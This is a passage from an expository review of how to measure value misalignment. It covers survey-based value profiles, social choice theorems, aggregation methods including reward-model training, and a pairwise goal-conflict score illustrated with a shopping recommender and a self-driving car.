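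They also suggest why the ranking is so widely shared. Societies need cooperation within families and other close groups, so parents and teachers everywhere encourage benevolence. Societies also need people who will work and solve problems, which favours self-direction. They must let members satisfy some of their own desires, but the pursuit of power easily harms others. If this is right, the ranking reflects lasting requirements of human life, and a company or state that put wealth and dominance above everything else would conflict with people's priorities almost everywhere.

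The correlations, however, compare only group averages. Two countries that were each evenly divided over liberty and security would have identical average profiles, but that similarity would not show whether their citizens agreed with one another. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports substantial differences between individuals and a similar order of average priorities in most groups. Even though teachers' and students' ratings correlated at 0.93, the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values. In the samples of Black Africans, conformity ranked first and self-direction was unusually low.

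Gabriel, by contrast, argues that people can agree on principles without having similar value profiles. He accepts that people hold reasonable but contrasting beliefs about value, and that building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on people who do not share it. He therefore looks for principles for a particular subject that people can accept for their own separate reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called such agreement an "overlapping consensus". Human rights are Gabriel's main candidate. Some people support them because they think human life is sacred, others because they see a contract between state and citizen, and others because rights tend to promote welfare. Supporters have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

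Gabriel also considers what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, would want opportunities for human control and limits on the gap between those who gain from AI and those who lose. The method comes from political theory about the state, and it also suits collective agents well. A researcher could count a company's human rights violations without knowing how its neighbours rank tradition and hedonism. This approach seems the best reply to the averaging problem, because it defines misalignment as a breach of shared limits rather than as distance from a value profile.

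### When broad values collide

A shared ranking of values can settle some conflicts. If one plan serves power and another serves benevolence, the average respondent almost anywhere would favour the second. But self-direction, universalism and security did not differ significantly in importance in Schwartz and Bardi's 13 broad samples, so the ranking does not clearly settle a choice between liberty and security, such as whether a city should put cameras in its public squares.

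Ratings also let respondents call both values very important without choosing between them. When they have to pick one, their answers differ. *Freedom or Security*, an analysis of the World Values Survey's most recent completed wave, reports that nearly 75% of people in the United States favoured freedom, the highest share of any country, while China and Indonesia were at the low end. In an older wave, tabulated in VoxDash's *Government responsibility*, about 58% of 77,818 respondents thought governments should put maintaining order first, and 42% preferred respect for individual freedom. So countries may differ more on some concrete choices than the ratings suggest.

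People also disagree about principles. Gabriel notes that people widely accept rights not to be harmed, but that these rule out only certain actions and give little guidance on what to prioritize. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. He also discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on five principles, including justice and fairness, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Some people think fairness concerns only how a system makes decisions, while others think it also covers who ends up better or worse off, so the same bank lending policy could seem fair to the first group and unfair to the second.

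*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites evidence from AI training, where people or models judge which of two answers better fits a set of principles. In a substantial portion of cases, the principles conflict or favour neither answer, so someone has to interpret them, and two people who endorse the same principles can interpret them differently.

People who share broad values therefore still agree on some trade-offs, mostly those in which one side has little support anywhere. That agreement can justify calling an agent misaligned if it tortures prisoners or knowingly sells poisonous food. It is a poor basis for scoring a tax policy or a content rule, for which researchers need to ask people about the problem area itself. They also need to ask about the agent, because Schwartz's respondents rate guiding principles for their own lives, and someone who cares little about wealth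 may still want their pension fund to seek high returns.

### Who is missing from the surveys

Any average or count of types covers only the people researchers reached. The European Social Survey aims to cover people aged 15 and over in private households, which leaves out younger children and people in prisons or care homes. Zhu and colleagues warn that the World Values Survey may underrepresent some marginalized cultural groups. Schwartz and Bardi's comparison used 13 broad national samples, but China's consisted of factory workers in Shanghai, and South Africa's of employed white people in one town.

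A survey can reach people and still measure their values poorly. Schwartz and Bardi acknowledge that rating abstract values on a numerical scale does not suit some of the world's population. In six samples from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the answers did not separate all ten values. Schwartz and Bardi think unreliable data partly explain why these samples fit the shared ranking badly, though they also see a consistent alternative order across the African samples. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the largest exception to the shared ranking is due to real disagreement rather than poor measurement.

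People who do not yet exist cannot answer a survey, whereas children can answer some questions and adults who know them can report their needs. Future people's interests enter a survey only if living people care about them, and Gabriel argues that this concern is likely to fade for more distant generations. A state could drain an aquifer with the full approval of its present citizens, and a score based only on their values would show perfect alignment. Gabriel prefers to start from the claim that future people matter in their own right.

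Animals raise the same difficulty in the present. A meat company may do what its customers, workers and shareholders want, and a survey of those people will not show any conflict with the interests of the animals it keeps. Researchers could add evidence about the animals' welfare, or count only the values that people hold on animals' behalf. With the second method, the weight given to an animal's suffering depends on how many respondents care about it.

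## Combining many people's values into one standard

An aggregation rule combines many value profiles or rankings into one. Anyone who compares a company or a state with "what people value" uses such a rule, even if they only average survey answers, and the choice of rule can change the misalignment score. Economists and philosophers study these rules in a field called social choice theory. Some of their best-known proofs show that no rule can do everything one might want.

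### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

Suppose a state can spend a surplus on hospitals, police or tax cuts, and its citizens fall into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospitals | Police | Tax cuts |
| 2 | Police | Tax cuts | Hospitals |
| 3 | Tax cuts | Hospitals | Police |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each citizen ranks the options consistently, as the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. For example, two thirds of citizens might prefer hospitals to police, two thirds police to tax cuts, and two thirds tax cuts to hospitals. There is then no consistent majority ranking to compare the state with, and whichever option the state chooses, two thirds of its citizens would prefer a specific alternative. If parliament votes on two of the options and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always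 wins.

Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other rule could avoid such trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- **Any rankings:** the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- **A social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the result.
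- **No dictator:** nobody's preferences prevail in every case regardless of what others want.
- **Independence:** the result for any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting on pairs fails to give a social ordering, as the cycle shows.

The Borda count always gives an ordering but violates independence. With four options, it awards four points for each first place, three for each second place, and so on. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B falls to 9 points and A wins, even though no voter has changed their ranking of A against B. The first voter may have moved B on purpose to make A win. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that he had intended his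 scheme for honest people.

One can also drop the requirement that the rule work for every possible set of rankings. If everyone has a favourite speed limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it, majority votes between pairs of limits cannot produce a cycle, and the median voter's favourite wins. A researcher could reasonably measure a state's speed limit against that median. But choices among hospitals, police and tax cuts do not fall along a single line, so whether a majority standard exists may depend on the problem area.

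Arrow's theorem concerns only rankings. A ranking shows that someone prefers hospitals to police, but not how strongly, so it gives no way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Arrow left strength out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. But surveys of values usually collect ratings, and a rule that orders options by their median rating meets versions of all Arrow's conditions if the number of people is odd. This works only if the ratings mean the same thing to everyone. If one person's "very important" is another's "fairly important", and nobody knows how their standards differ, the ratings contain no more usable information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies.

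Amartya Sen showed that an impossibility remains even if we know exactly how strong each of a person's preferences is relative to their other preferences. To avoid it, we also need to compare the strength of preferences between people.

### Harsanyi's theorem and its missing weights

Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) sets out a theorem that many people read as a defence of adding up utilities. It uses people's preferences over gambles to measure the strength of their preferences numerically. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, we can set the utility of A at 1 and of C at 0. If they are indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.7.

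Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem's conditions. Each person's ranking of gambles must follow the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The social ranking must follow them too. Finally, if a gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it must be at least as good socially, and if it is also better for someone, it must be better socially. Then some choice of positive weights *w* makes the social value of any outcome *x* a weighted sum of individual utilities:

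*W*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)

This result rules out, for example, a social standard based only on how the worst-off person fares, but it does not determine the weights. Suppose Ann wants a new road and Bob does not. Ann's utility is 1 with the road and 0 without it, and Bob's is the reverse. With equal weights, the two options tie. If we double Ann's numbers, they still describe the same preferences, including every gamble she would accept, because utility has no natural unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But the road now has the higher total. To break the tie fairly, we would need to know whether Ann really cares more than Bob, and we cannot learn that from their choices among gambles.

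Greaves accepts this criticism, so the theorem supports a weighted sum at most. Mononen shows in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that the problem arises only with plain sums. If society also gives extra weight to whoever is worst off, its choices change when a different person becomes the worst off. An observer could then work out when two people are equally well off, and so put their utilities on a common scale. This method requires a known social ranking, so it is of little help to a researcher trying to construct one from a survey.

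Sen and John Weymark also object that utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being. A cautious person and a bold one might get the same benefit from a pay rise but accept different gambles to obtain it. Greaves replies that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not pick out one exact numerical scale, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) answer Sen by assuming that a utilitarian ranking of risk-free outcomes exists and extends to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. They show that anyone who accepts those conditions must rank social states by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum, but neither their reply nor Greaves's specifies the weights.

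The conditions are also open to dispute. Suppose two people each need the only dose of a medicine, and giving it to either would be equally good. If the social ranking follows expected utility theory, tossing a coin for the dose is no better than handing it to one of them, although the coin toss seems fairer. The condition about agreement is doubtful when people hold different factual beliefs. Two villages might both support a dam because each expects to get most of the water. At least one village must be wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence that the dam is good for them.

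Measuring misalignment against a combined standard requires choosing how much each person's concerns count, and researchers often make this choice without mentioning it. For example, if every person's value profile must add up to 1, each person has the same total influence to divide among the values, so someone who cares intensely about politics counts the same as someone who barely cares. This is a defensible way to treat people equally, but it is the researchers' decision, not a survey finding.

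### Choosing the closest profile

If researchers have everyone's value profiles on a common scale, they can look for the single profile that is closest to all of them. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, developed a general method for this, called ℓp-regression. For one value, let *x*ᵢ be the weight that person *i* gives it, *w*ᵢ that person's influence, and *s* the weight in the common standard. The method picks the *s* that makes this total distance as small as possible:

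(*w*₁|*x*₁ − *s*|ᵖ + *w*₂|*x*₂ − *s*|ᵖ + … + *w*ₙ|*x*ₙ − *s*|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The parameter *p* sets how much large disagreements matter. When *p* is 1, a disagreement twice as large counts twice as much. When *p* is 2, it counts four times as much before the root is taken. As *p* goes to infinity, only the largest disagreement counts.

Suppose three equal groups give privacy weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. One company gives it 0.5 and a rival gives it 0.2.

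| *p* | Common standard | Distance from the three groups | Distance from the company | Distance from the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1, 0, 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Towards infinity | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |

The standard is the median when *p* is 1, the mean when *p* is 2, and the midpoint between the two extremes as *p* goes to infinity. The company at 0.5 is then 0.3, 0.1 or 0 away from "human values", respectively, even though the company and the population stay the same. The choice of *p* also determines which company looks better aligned. The rival is perfectly aligned at *p* = 1 but further from the standard than the company at the other two settings.

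Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* an "ethical principle" and label *p* = 1 utilitarian and *p* = infinity egalitarian, but these labels can mislead. At *p* = 1, the standard is the median, which stays at 0.2 whether the group at 0.9 moves to 0.3 or to 1, so it doesn't reflect how strongly that group disagrees. Minimizing total distance is utilitarian only if each person's loss is proportional to their distance from the standard. If losses grow with the square of the distance, minimizing their sum gives the mean instead. At *p* = infinity, the people with the most extreme weights determine the standard, however few they are, so one careless survey answer could change it.

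Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, tried the method on data from 795 residents of a Dutch municipality who had taken part in an energy policy consultation. The data included each resident's ranking of five values. At *p* = 1, cost-effectiveness tied for first with nature and landscape. For every *p* they tried from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness alone came first. At *p* = ∞, all five values tied, so the standard gave no value priority over another.

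The method did even worse at both extremes when it combined residents' views on which values supported which policies. About 45% of residents linked leadership to having the municipality take charge, and about 40% linked self-determination to letting residents generate their own energy. But no link had majority support, so the standard at *p* = 1 contained none of them. At *p* = ∞, every link scored 0.5, because at least one resident had made it and at least one had not. Only the mean preserved the pattern in the answers. This seems a good practical reason to use the mean with yes-or-no data, even though the result may not match any real person's views.

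The 2022 and 2024 papers also used the European Values Study to build a standard for 34 countries. They treated the share of people who called religion important in their lives as a country's preference for religiosity over "permissiveness". This is crude, and the 2022 paper presents the exercise only as an illustration. Above 0.5, the combined standard prefers religiosity:

| *p* | Countries weighted equally | Countries weighted by population |
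|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With population weights, Europe's combined preference is for permissiveness at *p* = 2 and religiosity at *p* = 3. The two columns agree at *p* = ∞ because the weights have no effect there. The value in that case, 0.580, is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and the Czech Republic (0.22), so these two countries set the standard for about 687 million people. Everyone in Germany and France could change their minds without affecting it, provided neither country became more extreme than Georgia or the Czech Republic.

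A researcher who reports a distance from a combined profile should at least report *p* and the weights, and preferably show the result for several values of *p*. If an agent is far from the standard at every value of *p*, that finding does not depend on the choice of *p*. In the example, the order of the two companies reverses as *p* changes, so their ranking does depend on it.

### Several agreements instead of one

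*Finding our common moral values*, a 2025 workshop paper, reported that researchers had proposed only one method for aggregating value systems. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026), Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues have since offered an alternative that lets people form separate groups, each with its own standard.

Each person starts with weights for the values and a table of how well each option serves each value. They also have confidence bounds, which limit how far a shared standard may be from their own position. The method then works as follows:

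1. It links any two people whose positions are within both people's bounds.
2. In each round, it moves each person's provisional position a little towards those of the people they are linked to, and a little back towards the position they started with.
3. It updates the links, dropping pairs that are now too far apart and adding pairs that have come close enough.
4. When the positions settle, everyone in a connected group shares the same standard, and people in different groups have different ones.

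The pull back to the starting position is stronger on values a person cares about more. If someone gives a value the weight *a* and the group proposes *b*, their loss on that value is ((*b* − *a*)/(1 − *a*))². A move of 0.1 produces a loss of about 0.016 if *a* is 0.2 and about 0.063, four times as much, if *a* is 0.6. Each group adopts the standard that minimizes its members' total loss.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 876 participants in the Dutch consultation, setting the bounds from the distances between pairs of participants. The tightest bounds produced 45 groups, many with a single member, and looser ones produced 8, 3 and 1. With 8 groups, one group's favourite policy, becoming the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands, was another group's least favourite. European countries formed 11, 2 or 1 groups, depending on the bounds. When there were two, one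 consisted mostly of Eastern European countries, along with Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity, while the other was mainly Western European and leaned towards permissiveness. Both rated divorce more favourably than parenting by same-sex couples.

Participants were generally closer to their group's standard than to the single standards from ℓp-regression. This is useful, but some improvement is almost guaranteed, since 45 standards can fit 876 people better than one can. A stronger test would be whether people accept the agreements after seeing the results. The researchers also chose the bounds, and therefore the number of groups, without asking participants how far they were willing to compromise.

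In the privacy example, bounds of 0.2 would put the groups at 0.1 and 0.2 together and leave the group at 0.9 alone. The company at 0.5 would be between 0.3 and 0.4 away from the first two groups' shared standard and 0.4 away from the third group's, so it could no longer get a perfect score by taking a position between people who disagree.

### Training AI as aggregation

Developers of language models also combine many people's preferences, often without describing it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to fit a "reward model" that scores each answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the people disagree, the scores depend on the rule used to combine their preferences. A team of AI agents built on the model may inherit these combined preferences.

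Conitzer and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should choose this rule deliberately. Developers have to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it, and social choice theorists have long studied such decisions. One proposal is to have several people rank the same answers, combine their rankings with an explicit voting rule, and train the reward model on the result. The paper also discusses independence of clones, the property that adding a near-copy of an option does not change which of the other options wins. This property is relevant because language models can easily produce many near-copies of an answer.

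*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a reward model trained in the standard way implicitly ranks answers by Borda count when people's choices depend on something missing from the data, such as who they are or what they were asked to look for.

The usual model assumes that people choose answer *x* over answer *y* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))), where *r* is an answer's score. Fitting the scores to the data makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If each pair of answers comes up equally often, an answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by actual wins, which is the Borda order.

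This can override a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A, where C is a slightly worse copy of B.

| Answer | Share of wins against the others | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of people prefer A to both alternatives. Without C, A would win. The developer can therefore change, perhaps by accident, which answer the model learns to give by including a poor copy of one of the answers. Anyone who used the scores to measure "what people want" would have the same problem.

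Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range can be a sign that people disagree or are judging by different criteria. They tested this on data in which some people judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When they penalized answers with uncertain scores, the reward model was less likely to favour harmful replies to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

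The Borda result concerns which answers win. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang study how much well-being can be lost through that choice. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility that a training method achieves. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person whose utilities for two answers differ by *d* picks the one with higher utility with probability 1/(1 + e^−β*d*). The higher β is, the more reliably people choose what they prefer.

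Suppose β is 10, and 70% of people get a utility of 0.1 from answer X and 0 from Y, while the other 30% get 0 from X and 1 from Y. The 70% choose X about 73% of the time, and the 30% almost always choose Y. X therefore wins about 51% of all comparisons, but its average utility is 0.07, less than a quarter of Y's 0.30. The comparisons don't reflect the size of this loss because nobody can choose Y more than 100% of the time, however strongly they prefer it.

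Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang prove that, for large β, no method that learns only from such comparisons can guarantee a distortion much below β/2. Nash learning from human feedback achieves about β/2. It looks for an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that no alternative beats in a majority of comparisons. If people disagreed in a cycle, as in the hospitals example, it would give each option a third of the time. Standard training has a distortion of at least about β. When developers also keep the trained model close to the original one, as is usual, the distortion can grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on which pairs people compare.

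These are worst cases, so they do not show how much utility today's models lose. They also depend on putting everyone's utilities on one scale from 0 to 1. Arrow rejected this comparison between people, and Harsanyi's theorem does not provide it. But when it matters how strongly people feel, it is still sound advice to ask them that instead of only counting which answer they picked.

### Preferences and the reasons behind them

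Better voting rules cannot recover information that nobody collected. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences fail to capture much of the meaning of people's values. Suppose two residents want a lower speed limit near a school, one to protect children and the other to reduce noise. Their preferences are the same. If every car became silent, the second resident might change their mind, but a record of the two votes would not show this. A state relying on that record could also reduce noise in a way that made the road more dangerous.

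Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman offered an alternative in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Their method produces a "moral graph", a map of values and of people's judgments about which are wiser in which situations. A language model first interviews each participant about how an AI should respond to a difficult question and what they would pay attention to when making a good choice, then summarizes the answer on a "values card". Participants then read stories about someone who moves from acting on one value to acting on another in some situation, and say whether that person has become wiser. Each judgment that the person has become wiser adds support for a link from the first value to the second. The values judged wisest for a situation can then guide the AI in it.

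The study tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including how to advise a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and about 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not ranked highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although the researchers had not decided in advance who counted as an expert.

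Participants liked the process even on a hard subject, which is encouraging and matters for legitimacy, but their approval is weaker evidence that the graph captured their values correctly. The language model wrote the summaries and the stories, and may have made people's values sound more alike, or more agreeable, than they were. Asking which value is wiser is also still a vote, though on a different question. Two people who firmly disagree about abortion might both endorse "helping her think for herself" and then disagree about what a helpful adviser would say. The moral graph seems more useful for finding out what an agent should consider than for deciding whether its final choice was right.

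Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that there is a shared objective for any of these methods to find. They argue that societies work despite deep disagreement because they have ways to resolve conflicts, and that aiming for alignment may lead one group to impose its values on others. Their argument is a good reason for caution about giving a powerful agent one combined profile as its goal, but a weaker reason not to measure misalignment, since courts, elections and negotiations all work better when people know who disagrees with whom. A researcher who accepted the argument could also check whether a company followed the procedures people use to settle disagreements, for example by obeying a court ruling it disliked. This check would not need a combined profile, but it would miss any harm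 that the procedures allow.

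## The chance that two agents hold conflicting goals

Researchers can also measure misalignment without combining everyone's values into one standard of what "the people" want. Kierans and colleagues score a population by the chance that two randomly drawn members hold conflicting goals, an idea that comes from a measure of public controversy. To calculate the score, researchers need only list the goals that people, companies and AI systems hold and judge how badly each pair of goals conflicts.

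### A measure of public controversy

Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017), in *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, defined the "contention" of a topic in a population as the chance that two people drawn at random from that population hold conflicting stances on it. Controversy then depends on the population, which explains how the public can disagree about climate change and evolution while scientists often insist that there is no controversy about either.

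Suppose a share *p*₁ of people hold one stance and a share *p*₂ hold the opposite one. Two people chosen at random conflict with probability 2*p*₁*p*₂, because either stance may come up first. With more than two stances, the probability is the sum of this product over every pair of stances. If *k* stances are equally popular, the sum is (*k* − 1)/*k*, its highest possible value. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues divide by this maximum so that contention ranges from 0 to 1. With two stances, contention is 4*p*₁*p*₂.

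The measure has been applied to opinion polls and votes, including data from iSideWith, a website that matches users to political candidates. The splits for the three iSideWith questions below are calculated from the scores, assuming everyone answered.

| Question | Population | Split | Contention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the European Union? | UK voters, 2016 | 51.9% to 48.1% | 1.00 |
| Leave the European Union? | Gibraltar's voters, 2016 | 4.1% to 95.9% | 0.16 |
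| Keep protecting national parks? | US iSideWith users | About 93% to 7% | 0.26 |
| Background checks for gun buyers? | US iSideWith users | About 89% to 11% | 0.39 |
| Formally declare war on ISIS? | US iSideWith users | Closer than 55% to 45% | Over 0.99 |

The scale is not intuitive. Even a majority as large as 89% to 11% has a contention of 0.39, and any split closer than 55% to 45% has almost the same contention as a tie.

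Surveys by the Pew Research Center supported the idea that contention depends on who is in the population. Among members of a large American scientific association, 98% said that humans had evolved, so contention was at most 0.08. Among US adults, 31% said that humans had always existed in their present form, so contention could be as high as 0.86. On fracking and offshore drilling, the two populations were about equally divided.

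Contention does not show which side has more support. In Gallup polls, contention over marijuana legalization was low in the early 1970s, when less than 20% of Americans were in favour, and peaked when support passed 50% in about 2012. It would be the same at 80% support as at 20%, even though a state that banned the drug would agree with most people at 20% and defy them at 80%.

People who hold no stance count as conflicting with nobody, so including them lowers the measured contention. In the 2016 US presidential election, contention between the supporters of the two main candidates was 0.89. It fell to 0.31 when Dori-Hacohen and colleagues added the estimated 41.1% of eligible voters who had not voted. Both people in a pair need a stance to conflict, so the original figure is multiplied by the square of the 58.9% turnout (0.89 × 0.589² = 0.31). Treating non-voters as having no stance is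 reasonable if they really had no preference, but some may have cared a great deal and been unable to get to a polling station.

Dividing by the maximum causes another difficulty, because a rare answer can lower contention sharply. If people split evenly between two answers, contention is 1. If one respondent in a thousand then picks a third answer, the maximum rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and contention drops to about 0.75. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues acknowledge that this correction makes it harder to compare topics with different numbers of stances.

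Contention also leaves out how much a topic matters. An online poll about "The Dress", a photo that some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold, had a contention of 0.88, almost the same as the election. Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan therefore added a second quantity in *Modeling Controversy within Populations*: importance, the share of the population that a topic affects. They tested both on Wikipedia by estimating conflict between pairs of editors and checking whether the scores ranked known controversial articles above others. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one 0.5. Contention alone scored 0.649, the same as an existing method, and contention multiplied by importance scored 0.660. The result is modest and the improvement small, but the experiment tests whether the measure can predict something other than the poll it came from.

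### From stances to goals

Kierans and colleagues replaced stances with goals and allowed AI systems into the population. Their model has these parts:

- The **agents** are the *n* members of the population, human or artificial.
- In each **problem area**, an agent holds at most one goal and may hold none.
- The **conflict value** *c* of two goals is the probability that they are incompatible, from 0 for fully compatible goals to 1 for mutually exclusive ones. It is always 0 for two identical goals, and for any pair in which one agent has no goal.
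- The **weight** *w* is how much an agent cares about a problem area, from 0 to 1.

If we leave the weights aside for now, the population score for one problem area is the average conflict value over all pairs of agents:

population score = (sum of *c* over all pairs) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

When all the goals exclude one another, each pair with different goals adds 1 and each pair with the same goal adds 0. Suppose ten residents have to agree on a speed limit. Five want 30 miles per hour, three want 20 and two want 40. There are 5 × 3 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 31 conflicting pairs out of 45, so the score is 0.69.

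If *k* mutually exclusive goals have equally many supporters, the score is close to (*k* − 1)/*k* in a large population, which is 0.5 for two goals, 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four. To see why, draw one agent. Of the other *n* − 1 agents, *n* − *n*/*k* hold a different goal, so the chance of conflict is

(*n* − *n*/*k*)/(*n* − 1) = ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × (*n*/(*n* − 1))

Kierans and colleagues describe (*k* − 1)/*k* as an upper limit, but the second factor is always greater than 1, so evenly divided populations score above that limit and approach it as they grow. Two opposed agents score 1, a board of four split down the middle scores 0.67, and an evenly split parliament of 600 scores 0.501. The 2017 model did not have this effect because it allowed the same person to be drawn twice. The difference is negligible for a country, but it makes a small committee look more misaligned than a large electorate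 with the same split.

To include importance, Kierans and colleagues multiply each pair's conflict value by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights, √(*w*₁*w*₂), and then average the results over the problem areas:

overall score = average over areas of [average over pairs of *c* × √(*w*₁*w*₂)]

With weights below 1, the score is no longer the chance that two agents conflict. A score of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of pairs conflict completely over something vital to them, or that every pair conflicts completely over something each agent gives a weight of 0.2.

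### The shopping example, pair by pair

In one of Kierans and colleagues' case studies, the recommender in a large retailer's app suggests what a customer should buy. It helps the customer order groceries quickly, but late one night it also leads them to buy clearance holiday decorations they don't need. The customer feels guilty and returns the decorations, which costs the retailer money too.

For groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price (weight 0.8), the retailer wants higher net profits (0.9) and the recommender is built to maximize the value of the basket at checkout (1.0). For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying (0.6), the retailer wants to clear its stock (0.7) and the recommender has the same goal (1.0). Each entry below is a conflict value multiplied by the geometric mean of two weights.

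| Pair | Groceries | Household goods |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 × 0.849 = 0.085 | 0.5 × 0.648 = 0.324 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.1 × 0.894 = 0.089 | 0.9 × 0.775 = 0.697 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 × 0.949 = 0.095 | 0.3 × 0.837 = 0.251 |
| Average of the three pairs | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The overall score is 0.26, the average of the scores for the two areas. It describes neither area well, so a customer deciding whether to trust the app would want the separate scores.

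Splitting the score by pair is more informative. In household goods, the conflict between customer and recommender is the largest source, at 55% of the total. The two pairs that include the customer supply about 80%, compared with 75% for the recommender's pairs and 45% for the retailer's. Each agent belongs to two of the three pairs and would be involved in 67% of the total if all pairs contributed equally, so the customer's share is only moderately high.

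This suggests what to fix. According to an earlier version of the paper by Kierans and colleagues, the recommender counts sales before returns. Suppose the retailer told it to count sales after returns, and this removed the recommender's conflict with the retailer and lowered its conflict with the customer from 0.9 to 0.5. The household score would then fall from 0.42 to 0.24. The conflict between the customer and the retailer would be unchanged and would account for almost half of the remaining score.

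### What the simulations show

Kierans and colleagues also ran five sets of simulations with up to 1,000 agents to see how the score changes with each of its inputs.

They first gave agents random goals in one to five problem areas, with three mutually exclusive goals in each. Scores varied widely between runs for small populations but settled near 0.67 as the population grew, regardless of the number of areas. When they varied the number of goals, *k*, instead, the score settled near (*k* − 1)/*k*, as the formula predicts.

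Another simulation varied how the population was divided between goals. With two goals, the score is highest when half the agents hold each, and it falls as one goal becomes more common. If 90% of a large population share a goal, the score is 0.18. The maximum score rises with the number of equally popular goals.

They also lowered the weight that supporters of one goal gave to a single problem area. With two goals, lowering this weight to 0 removes all misalignment in that area, because every conflicting pair includes one of those supporters. With four equally popular goals, the other three groups still conflict with one another, so the area's score only halves, from 0.75 to 0.375. Because of the square root, reducing one side's weight from 1 to 0.25 halves a pair's contribution instead of quartering it.

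Finally, Kierans and colleagues varied the conflict values across areas and found that only the average mattered. Three areas with conflict values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 gave about the same overall score as a single area at 0.5. They see this as a strength because it gives a holistic view of misalignment. But a population with one bitter dispute and one area of complete agreement can score the same as a population with two mild disputes, even though the two situations call for different remedies.

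Most of these results follow from the formula, so the simulations can check that the formula behaves as its designers intended. They cannot show that a higher score is associated with more complaints, lawsuits or harm in the real world.

### The self-driving car

The other case study uses CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard for self-driving software. A pedestrian appears unexpectedly in front of a car, which must brake or swerve. The problem areas are eight kinds of event that the leaderboard penalizes. Both agents want to avoid all eight, but Kierans and colleagues assume that the agents may conflict over how to do so.

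| Event to avoid | Car's weight | Pedestrian's weight | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Running a red light | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Blocking the route | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Driving too slowly | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
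| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

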